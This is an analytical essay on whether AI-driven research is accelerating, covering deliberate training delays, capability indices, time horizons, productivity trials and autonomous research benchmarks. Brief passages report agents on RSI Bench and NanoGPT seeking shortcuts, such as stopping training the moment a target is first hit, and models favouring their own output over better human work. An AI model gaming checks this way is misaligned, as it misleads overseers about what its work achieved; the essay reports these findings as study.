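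Testing may take more time as models improve. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a minimum testing period that starts at 10 days and might rise to 90. annawang notes that some problems are hard to find in a short test, such as those that appear when many copies of a model work together or when a model works on long tasks. Burtsev adds that human review, secure execution and the capacity to run experiments can become bottlenecks as the volume of AI research grows. Staff who receive four times as many results may not be able to check them four times as fast, in which case the 12 weeks of research in the example would not shrink to three.

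### Deliberate delays

A company can also lengthen its cycle on purpose. Amodei announced in November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). He said no security incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants legislation to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

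These policies could hide a large speedup in research. In the example above, AI shortened a 20-week cycle to 11 weeks. The table shows what an observer would see if the company added one deliberate delay and everything else stayed the same.

| Deliberate delay | Length of cycle | Apparent speedup from the original 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 weeks | 1.8-fold |
| 14 days before research use | 13 weeks | 1.5-fold |
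| Six weeks before training | 17 weeks | 1.2-fold |
| 60 days before research use | 19.6 weeks | 1.02-fold |
| 90 days before research use | 23.9 weeks | None: the cycle is longer than before |

AI makes the research work four times as fast in every row. A company with a long enough wait could stay below a threshold based on wall-clock time, such as one OpenAI uses, no matter how much its research sped up. Conversely, if the company drops a six-week delay, its next cycle takes 11 weeks instead of 17, which looks like a 1.5-fold acceleration even if the research is no faster.

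The table assumes that one cycle ends before the next begins. If cycles overlap, a fixed wait may not affect the interval between generations. Suppose models finish training in weeks 0, 8 and 16. With a 14-day wait, researchers start using them in weeks 2, 10 and 18, still eight weeks apart. The wait has lengthened the feedback loop, but tracking only the interval would not reveal this.

Subtracting a known delay from the cycle's length partly corrects for it, but this requires knowing how long the cycle would otherwise have taken. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Archimedes asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished a round of pre-training and moved on to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Nothing Amodei has published rules this out.

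OpenAI also had a delay in 2026. Kahn (2026) reported in August that it had paused training for two weeks after a hack involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. After Anthropic temporarily changed its pace in other ways, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Predictable delays would also be easier to remove from the data.

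A delay can lengthen one cycle considerably but have little effect on the overall pace of progress, because research continues during the delay and the later run can use better methods. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, six weeks of research makes methods about 30% more efficient. A run that would have taken 90 days in November then takes 69 in January, which by itself recovers half of the six-week delay. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled this delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reported the result in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

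Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, since a six-week delay may erase much of Anthropic's lead over a rival even if it hardly changes when dangerous capabilities arrive.

The 14-day wait would have a larger effect than the one-off delay if Anthropic kept it up, because it applies to every new frontier model. Lifland estimates that using it throughout the period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. Lifland calls the estimates for the longer wait highly uncertain, and generously assumes that it applies to every incremental improvement in a model.

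*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model and finds that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers lose little during the wait because they can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) reaches 84 days by assuming six more generations and no progress during each wait. Assuming no progress makes 84 days more of an upper limit than a forecast, and Häggström considers even that far too short.

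## Capability gains and whether they are speeding up

A company can halve its development cycle without making faster progress. If it goes from releasing one model a year that scores 14 points higher than the last on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to releasing two that each add seven points, its yearly gain is the same. Researchers therefore usually measure the gain per year and ask whether it is growing. The answer depends on how they fit the trend, which scale they use, and which models and tests they include.

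### How researchers detect an acceleration

A common method is to plot scores against release dates and fit a line whose slope can change at one date, the *break*:

score = a + bt + c × max(0, t − t₀)

Here t is time in years and t₀ is the time of the break. Scores rise by b points a year before the break and by b + c points a year after it, so progress has accelerated if c is positive. A line that can bend always fits past data at least as well as one that can't, so a better fit is weak evidence of acceleration. Analysts also need to check whether the bend helps to predict the scores of models left out of the fit.

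Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola (which reaches infinity at a finite date), on four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to the models released before a cutoff, measured the curve's prediction error over the next six months, then moved the cutoff forward and repeated the process. It also tried several ways of selecting models, such as taking only record-setters or only the main numbered releases, and a correction for the fact that more frequent releases can look like faster progress.

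Progress had sped up on three of the four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. On those three, the best predictions came from using one line for reasoning models and another for the rest, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, based on a coding benchmark named WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their training on such conditions. There was also only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change.

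One good invention can raise the pace of progress once, whereas a strong feedback loop should keep raising it. The comparison did not clearly distinguish the two, because several curves that keep getting steeper also predicted the data well.

Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on which model marks the break between the earlier and later periods. Epoch AI's scores rose by an average of 14.8 points a year from o1-mini (September 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025), and by 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026), so there is no acceleration. If the break is GPT-5 Pro, which came out two months after GPT-5 and scored only 0.3 points higher, the figures become 12.8 and 18.2, and progress seems to have sped up by more than 40%. This is weak evidence of acceleration because the effect disappears when the break moves by one model.

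### The public trends in late 2026

The units of the ECI are arbitrary. According to Globaia, a site that charts the index, Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI also refits the whole index as it adds models and tests, which can shift old scores by a few points.

According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. In another Epoch AI analysis, which has a break in the trend in April 2024, the rate of improvement rose from about 8 to about 15 points a year. In both, the pace changes in 2024, around when developers began to rely on reinforcement learning.

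It is less clear whether the pace changed again in 2026. The table compares the best score with the trend that Epoch AI fitted to record-setting models up to June 2026 and then extended.

| Date | Best model so far | ECI score | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 158.2 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 160.1 |
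| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 165.2 |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 167.9 |

An observer could have concluded in September that progress was slowing, since nobody had set a record for almost three months, and in November that it was accelerating. The score of 174 in Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November is at the top of the range that its trend gave for that date, about 164 to 174 with 90% probability.

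A change in the scale may account for part of the gap. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, while the November newsletter gave it 169. If a refit caused the difference, Fable 5.2 would score about 171 on the older scale, well inside the range. But OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 a week later, and two companies are less likely than one to have produced a fluke. The November scores are a reason to watch the next few releases, but they don't establish a new trend.

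METR's time horizon has also grown faster in recent years. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the revised estimates of January 2026, gives a doubling time of about four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and three months for those from 2025 alone. Doubling every four months multiplies the horizon by 8 in a year, and doubling every three months multiplies it by 16.

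Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement.

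The horizons of individual models are much less certain than the trend. METR's January suite had 31 tasks longer than eight hours, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest (METR, 2026). Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The interval is therefore consistent with anything from almost no progress to a 13-fold gain in the two and a half months between the models.

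Errors of this size need not affect the doubling time. If METR overestimated every human working time by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every alternative treatment of the human times, while a systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

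Whether progress appears to be accelerating can also depend on the success rate used. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at 50% success, but on it or slightly below at 80%. An acceleration that appears only at the lower success rate could be noise, or could mean that models are attempting harder tasks without becoming equally reliable.

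### Acceleration depends on the scale

Suppose four models, released at equal intervals, have time horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. Progress is accelerating when measured in hours, because the gains are 1, 2 and 4, but steady on a logarithmic scale, because each gain is one doubling. When METR or Epoch AI reports that the growth of time horizons has accelerated, it means that the doublings are coming faster, as they would if the last model had reached 16 hours instead of 8.

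The ECI has the same ambiguity, because progress that is linear on the index can be exponential in the time horizon. If the index rises by a steady 14 points a year while the horizon doubles every four months, a one-hour horizon grows by 7 hours in the first year and 56 in the second.

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no existing measure can show whether progress is accelerating. That would require a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. Lewis contends that benchmark scores and all other available measures track something related to capability but may distort its size.

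A sudden break in the trend is less affected by this problem than a gradual bend, because a smooth change of scale can turn any gradual upward curve into a straight line but cannot remove a break. Let y(t) be the score at time t, and let f be a smooth, rising function that converts it to another scale. The slope on the new scale is f′(y) × y′(t). The score itself does not jump at the break, so f′(y) is the same just before and just after it. If the original slope goes from 6 to 14, the slope on the new scale also changes by a factor of 14/6.

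This defence fails if the scale is uneven, and METR's may be. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human working time. In this analysis, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold gain.

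Leading models passed through this easy range after March 2024, when Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes. Some of the faster doubling since then may come from the tasks rather than from faster progress. But the ECI, which does not measure difficulty in human time, also shows a change of pace in 2024, so an uneven scale is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Very long tasks may distort the scale again. Cotra points out that a one-hour debugging task is hard to divide, but a project that takes months usually consists of many smaller jobs. Once AI agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks and coordinate with each other, they might manage far longer projects with little further improvement, and the horizon would then rise sharply. A commenter on Todd's essay doubted this, because being able to finish a weeks-long task doesn't make a junior programmer able to lead a years-long project.

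### Saturated tests and training towards tests

Steady progress will look like a slowdown on any fixed test as scores near the maximum. Epoch AI's mathematics index uses a standard formula that shows why. In its simplest form, the formula gives the chance of a correct answer as 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. Raising x from 0 to 1 lifts the chance from 50% to 73%, but raising it from 4 to 5 lifts it only from 98.2% to 99.3%.

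By late 2026, models had reached or come close to the maximum score on many tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. An index that combines many tests can keep rising after models reach such scores, but its top values then depend on the few tests that models have not yet mastered.

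The time horizon has the same problem. METR's suite had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours when Opus 4.6 came out, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In a May 2026 notice on its regularly updated results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. Adding longer tasks extends the range, but it also changes the test, which can make progress appear to speed up or slow down when it hasn't.

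Training towards tests has the opposite effect, because it can raise scores faster than general ability, even without cheating. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, and tasks of this kind are also convenient for benchmarks. The three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics. Answers in these fields are easy to check, and AI companies have deliberately targeted both.

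A single index can also hide differences between skills. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on the mathematics tests in the ECI and 164 on the software tests, while Claude Fable 5.1 led on software with 167. A gain in software engineering or experimental judgement probably matters more for recursive self-improvement than an equal gain in competition mathematics, unless gains in one skill carry over to the others.

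METR's November update included two tests of judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. These results show a gap in current ability. METR would need to repeat the tests on several generations of models to show whether judgement is improving more slowly than coding.

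### The Mythos Preview jump

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, led to a dispute that involved most of these problems. On the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index, the company's earlier models lay close to a straight line, and Mythos Preview was well above it. Anthropic calculated the change in slope for two breaks, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports the results:

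| Break | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The "eight months" figure comes from the second row. Two months passed between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and 4.28 times two is about 8.6 months of progress at the old rate. But the same article gives scores of about 153 and 161, based on Anthropic's chart, and that eight-point gain would have taken only about six months at the old rate. With so few models after the break, small changes in any score or in the announcement date change the slope a great deal. Moving the break back by one model cuts the ratio by more than half.

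Everyone in the dispute accepts that Mythos Preview was a large improvement on Opus 4.6, but they disagree about the cause and whether it would last. Anthropic wrote that it could confidently attribute the gains it had identified to human research. It had interviewed the people involved, who said that the AI models available at the time had not helped significantly. Anthropic withheld the details as "research-sensitive" but gave outside reviewers more information. If Anthropic is right, recursive self-improvement did not cause the acceleration in its models' scores.

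Todd thinks the most likely explanations are chance, catching up with competitors, and an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it was about five times as large. A company that normally triples its training compute for each new model can increase it ninefold once and get two models' worth of progress in one release, but it can't keep doing that. Outsiders could not test the compute explanation directly because Anthropic had not published the model's training compute.

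The other disagreement was about the public scale. Todd put Mythos Preview at about 161 on the ECI, using the writer Ramez Naam's conversion of Anthropic's scores. Epoch AI's later trend gives 159.5 for that date, with a 90% range from about 157 to 164, so the model was only slightly above the trend. The conversion may contain errors, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, because its score for Claude 3 Opus does not match the public one. It also uses Anthropic's own data, so it is not an independent measurement.

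Todd had also heard that Anthropic anchored its scale to the wrong model. The ECI sets the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130, but Anthropic reportedly used the improved October version, which scores 134.3 on the public index. If Anthropic also fixed GPT-5 at 150, the true gap of 15.7 points between the two anchors would become 20. All other gaps would also be 27% too large, and models above GPT-5 would score too high.

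This objection matters for comparisons with other companies but does not affect Anthropic's own acceleration. Stretching the scale multiplies the slopes before and after the break by the same factor, so the ratios of 1.86 and 4.28 do not change.

The two readings are compatible if Anthropic had been behind the trend. Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 on the public index, about 2.2 points below the trend for its release date. A score of 161 two months later is a gain of six points. Of these, 2.4 points are the trend's own rise over those two months, 2.2 come from catching up to it, and only about 1.5 are progress beyond it. Anthropic's models had sped up sharply, while the frontier as a whole had hardly changed pace.

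Todd proposed checking whether the next one or two big releases were also above the trend. GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.6 points above it in April and Claude Fable 5 was half a point above it in June, both well within the normal scatter. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, was back on the company's earlier trend line. The evidence up to September therefore favours a one-off jump over a lasting change of pace.

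AI may have contributed to capability gains in ways too small or too recent to appear in public scores. According to Newsroom America, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which relied largely on confidential evidence, suggested that AI might be about doubling the pace of progress at the company.

### Discoveries outside the benchmarks

If AI systems are becoming much better at research, the world should be making discoveries faster. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) collected public records of discoveries up to early August and looked for changes in slope around January 2026. It counted all discoveries, whether or not anyone credited AI, because the significance of announced AI-assisted discoveries is hard to assess.

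Disclosures of security vulnerabilities accelerated most sharply. The table gives the number disclosed in several software projects, with the 2026 figures also converted to a yearly rate.

| Software | Disclosed in 2025 | Disclosed in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Share of 2026 disclosures that credit AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8.3-fold | 42% |
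| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11-fold | At least 46% |
| Firefox (web browser) | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8-fold | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5-fold | 1.3% |

These counts overstate the growth in serious discoveries. More severe categories generally grew less, and 12 of the 15 cURL flaws whose discovery was credited to AI were rated low severity. Reported vulnerabilities rose 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, but those that attackers were known to have exploited rose only 10%. Exploitation can lag discovery by months or years, so that gap may narrow. Companies have also spent heavily searching for flaws, which could have raised the counts even if the models had not improved.

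In mathematics, METR found a probable acceleration but no good way to measure it. Monthly preprints in combinatorics nearly doubled between January and July 2026, from 377 to 743, but a preprint is not necessarily an important result. AI helped solve three problems from well-known lists during the year. These lists are short and solutions are rare, so even a major success hardly changes the statistics. In November, after the study, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The hypothesis was one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but its proof adds only one solution to each list that includes it.

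Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, found a similar gap between volume and content in academic papers. Researchers were producing more papers, with the fastest growth in AI, but the papers did not seem to contain more figures, tables or theorems than before. Output per author had risen mainly because papers had more co-authors.

The evidence on algorithms is the most relevant to recursive self-improvement. METR found no clear acceleration in the seven series, which included chess software, data compression, optimisation software, and competitions to train small neural networks quickly. The chess program Stockfish, for example, has improved by about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of a recent change. AI contributed to records in two of the training competitions, but its contributions were not unusually large.

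This result is surprising because AI companies often announce that their models have made their own software more efficient. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had cut Gemini's training time by 1%, and OpenAI said that work by GPT-5.6 had made text generation more than 15% more efficient. METR suggests that companies may be keeping their best methods secret. Some companies also limit how much their public models help with AI development, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, so outside programmers may have weaker tools than the companies' own staff. The public record is therefore good evidence against a broad acceleration in algorithms, but much weaker evidence about progress inside the leading companies.

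### Models at work

Another way to check benchmark gains is to give models ordinary work and grade it as an employer would. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on jobs that Epoch AI does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October, each averaging 65% of the marks.

In November, Hong (2026) reported on six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, including the two with the highest ECI scores. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, a serious weakness in a system meant to choose between research ideas. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing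 a data centre.

Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although their ECI scores were roughly equal. If the October and November marks are comparable, the Claude model improved by 17 points in one version and the OpenAI model did not improve, although both rose on the ECI. The sample is small and comes from a single employer, but it shows that equal ECI scores may be a poor guide to usefulness in research.

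Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison with data from AI companies. The time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores, at 80% success, are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reports for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. METR has always cautioned that its tasks are cleaner and better specified than real jobs, so a large gap is not surprising. If the gap were constant, horizons on real work would be shorter but would still double at the same rate. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation predicts. If that continues, the benchmark trend overstates both how much research models can already do and how fast they are improving at it.

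## How much of the research AI does

Faster progress can come from more money, staff or chips as well as from AI. To attribute a speedup to AI, an observer needs to know how much of the research AI does and how much slower the work would go without it.

AI's share of the work can grow a lot without speeding it up. If engineers have AI write all their code and spend the time they save checking it, AI's share of the code rises from zero to 100%, but the company produces no more than before.

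### Code and agent use

Anthropic attributed more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026 to Claude. This count is conservative because it includes only production code, and some of the lines not attributed to Claude came from other automatic tools. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

The company also reports that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Most of this growth was recent. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, puts output per person at 2.5 times the earlier level in late 2025 and 5.8 times in early 2026. The eightfold rise suggests that Claude's share is above 80%. If it were exactly 80%, engineers would be writing 1.6 times as much code themselves as they merged in total in 2024, which is implausible because they now write little by hand.

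Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. AI may use more lines for the same function, and staff may ask for code that nobody would have written by hand. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of software errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that this work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic is unlikely to have spent four years of an engineer's time on them, so Claude did not save the company that much work.

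AI-written code can also pass automated tests without being good enough to use. According to METR's *Notes*, open-source maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI agents' changes that passed the tests in a version of SWE-bench. Anthropic reviews code before merging it, which should remove many such changes, but human review has become a bottleneck there.

OpenAI has published more about how much its researchers use AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* estimates the recent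 growth from the company's data. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (2026) reports that some researchers' bills had reached $23,000 a day by November.

Running time and spending are inputs, so they measure only how heavily the company uses its agents. An agent may take eight hours over something a person would finish in one, or the reverse. What the agents do is more informative. OpenAI sorted their output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Use grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small fraction of the total.

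Researchers also ran more experiments each in August than in any month since OpenAI began tracking this in January 2025. One possible explanation is that the company's supply of chips had grown considerably. Researchers have also been asking their colleagues for less technical help, which is harder to attribute to having more chips. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours, and one team stopped holding them.

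### What staff report

Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks a severalfold gain is plausible, but that many respondents may not have considered the subtleties of the question.

METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and company founders, more detailed questions between February and April. It asked separately about *speed* (how much longer the same tasks would take without AI) and *value* (how much more useful a person's work is overall with AI). The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4-fold to twofold gain in value, depending on the question's wording. One reason for the gap is that people use AI for tasks that it does quickly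 but that matter little, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data.

The median respondent estimated that the gain in value was 1.3-fold in March 2025 and would be 2.5-fold in March 2027. The growth in these estimates would be informative even if people exaggerated, as long as they always did so by the same factor, but respondents gave all the estimates at once, so the trend reflects what they remember and expect. METR hopes to survey the same people again, which would test the trend better.

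METR found several reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who know that developers have overestimated AI's help in the past, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

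### Trials with and without AI

A randomised trial can measure uplift without relying on impressions. METR ran one between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. According to METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), though the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

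The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest, because the developers used older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the gap of about 40 percentage points between the developers' estimates and the measured effect is still a reason to be cautious about surveys. Newer models might have made people's estimates more accurate, or less accurate by making it even harder to imagine working without AI.

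METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together submitted more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (15% less to 9% more), so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they were holding back some tasks from the study. One developer completed none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI.

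A few missing tasks can greatly change a trial's result. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 10% of the time and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. AI reduces the total from 38 hours to 18.2, a saving of 52%. If the developer doesn't submit the long task because they might have to do it without AI, the measured saving is 10%.

METR (2026) examined 5,305 records of work that seven of its technical staff did with Claude Code in January 2026. METR used an AI model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, then compared this with the time its staff had spent. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold across the seven people. METR treats these figures as an upper limit on productivity gains because they cover only tasks for which people chose to use AI, including some they might never have done by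 hand.

The trials therefore probably understate uplift, while the transcripts overstate it. Neither included researchers at a leading AI company, who have better models and more chips than most developers.

### What AI can do without help

In tests of research ability, the AI works alone, so no one has to imagine how the work would have gone without it. The results vary widely with how much room for improvement the problem leaves.

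Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But Anthropic warns that the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so a real training run would not become 52 times as fast.

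The NanoGPT speedrun is a much harder version of a similar problem. It is a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy in the least time, always on the same eight chips. Competitors cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes in April 2026. By then, AI agents had contributed four of the recent records, according to METR (2026).

To compare agents with people on this problem, METR (2026) proposed the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which both achieve the same improvement. Agents usually do better than people on a small budget but run out of good ideas sooner, so people do better on budgets above the horizon. If agents did at least as well as people at every budget, the horizon would no longer exist, and AI could do that kind of research alone.

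METR interviewed two prolific contributors and estimated that a 1% speedup takes about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then gave six models up to $10,000 each for computation, starting from a record set in March 2026. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, achieved speedups of about 1.5% and 1%, with horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. People had put in work worth roughly $250,000.

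The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work. For Opus 4.8, it falls to $120 if the human work needed for a 1% speedup costs $1,000 instead of $2,500, and rises to $14,400 if that work costs $10,000. The project's maintainer judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth adopting. The agents mostly tried adjusting settings, although the maintainer praised GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads data.

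These results may be out of date. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. The starting code already included improvements made by AI, which left fewer easy gains for the agents to find.

Newer models did better, but far from perfectly, on RSI Bench, a set of 45 research tasks that the company Scale AI released on 2 December 2026. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, describe tasks from ten areas, such as choosing training data, designing models and making them cheaper to run. An agent gets a working solution and a budget of up to 12 hours on one H100 chip, or the equivalent on several. It then tries to improve the solution, and the graders test the result on data that the agent has not seen. The score is the share of the gap between the original solution and the best possible score that the agent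 closes:

score = 100 × (agent's result − starting result) / (best possible result − starting result)

If the starting solution gets 11% of problems right and the agent's solution gets 74%, the agent has gained 63 of a possible 89 percentage points, so it scores 71. Each of 13 models made three attempts at every task. GPT-6.2 Astra led with an average of 29.7, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 27.4. GPT-6 Astra, released about a month before its successor, scored 24.9. On tasks about pre-training, no model averaged more than 6.2.

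Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived. The low scores are good evidence against full automation, but AI can speed up research without being able to do all of it. A score of 29.7 doesn't mean that AI does 30% of the research or is 30% as good as a person, because the scale has no human baseline and its maximum may be unreachable. For example, if a model's error at predicting text is 3.5 and the best possible score is zero, reducing the error to 3.3 could be a substantial advance but would close less than 6% of the gap. Such targets may partly explain the weak results on pre-training.

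The agents' behaviour is harder to explain by the scale. They stopped early, tested the wrong ideas and looked for shortcuts. METR saw similar behaviour on NanoGPT, where agents tried tricks such as ending training as soon as the model first reached the target.

Anthropic obtained a much better result on the more open-ended problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential. Claude agents closed 97%, but they used $18,000 of computation and worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two people. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it. The method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

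Anthropic has tried to measure judgement separately, using 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed other Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A judge model that was shown how the session ended rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the researcher's choice in 51% of cases, and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

The improvement between models is useful evidence, but the 64% is not a fair comparison with people because Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had done badly. On 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A company that let Claude decide would lose many good choices, since it can't know in advance which of its researchers' choices are bad.

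OpenAI has measured how often agents complete real research tasks without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, so changes in these rates could reflect changes in the tasks as well as in the models.

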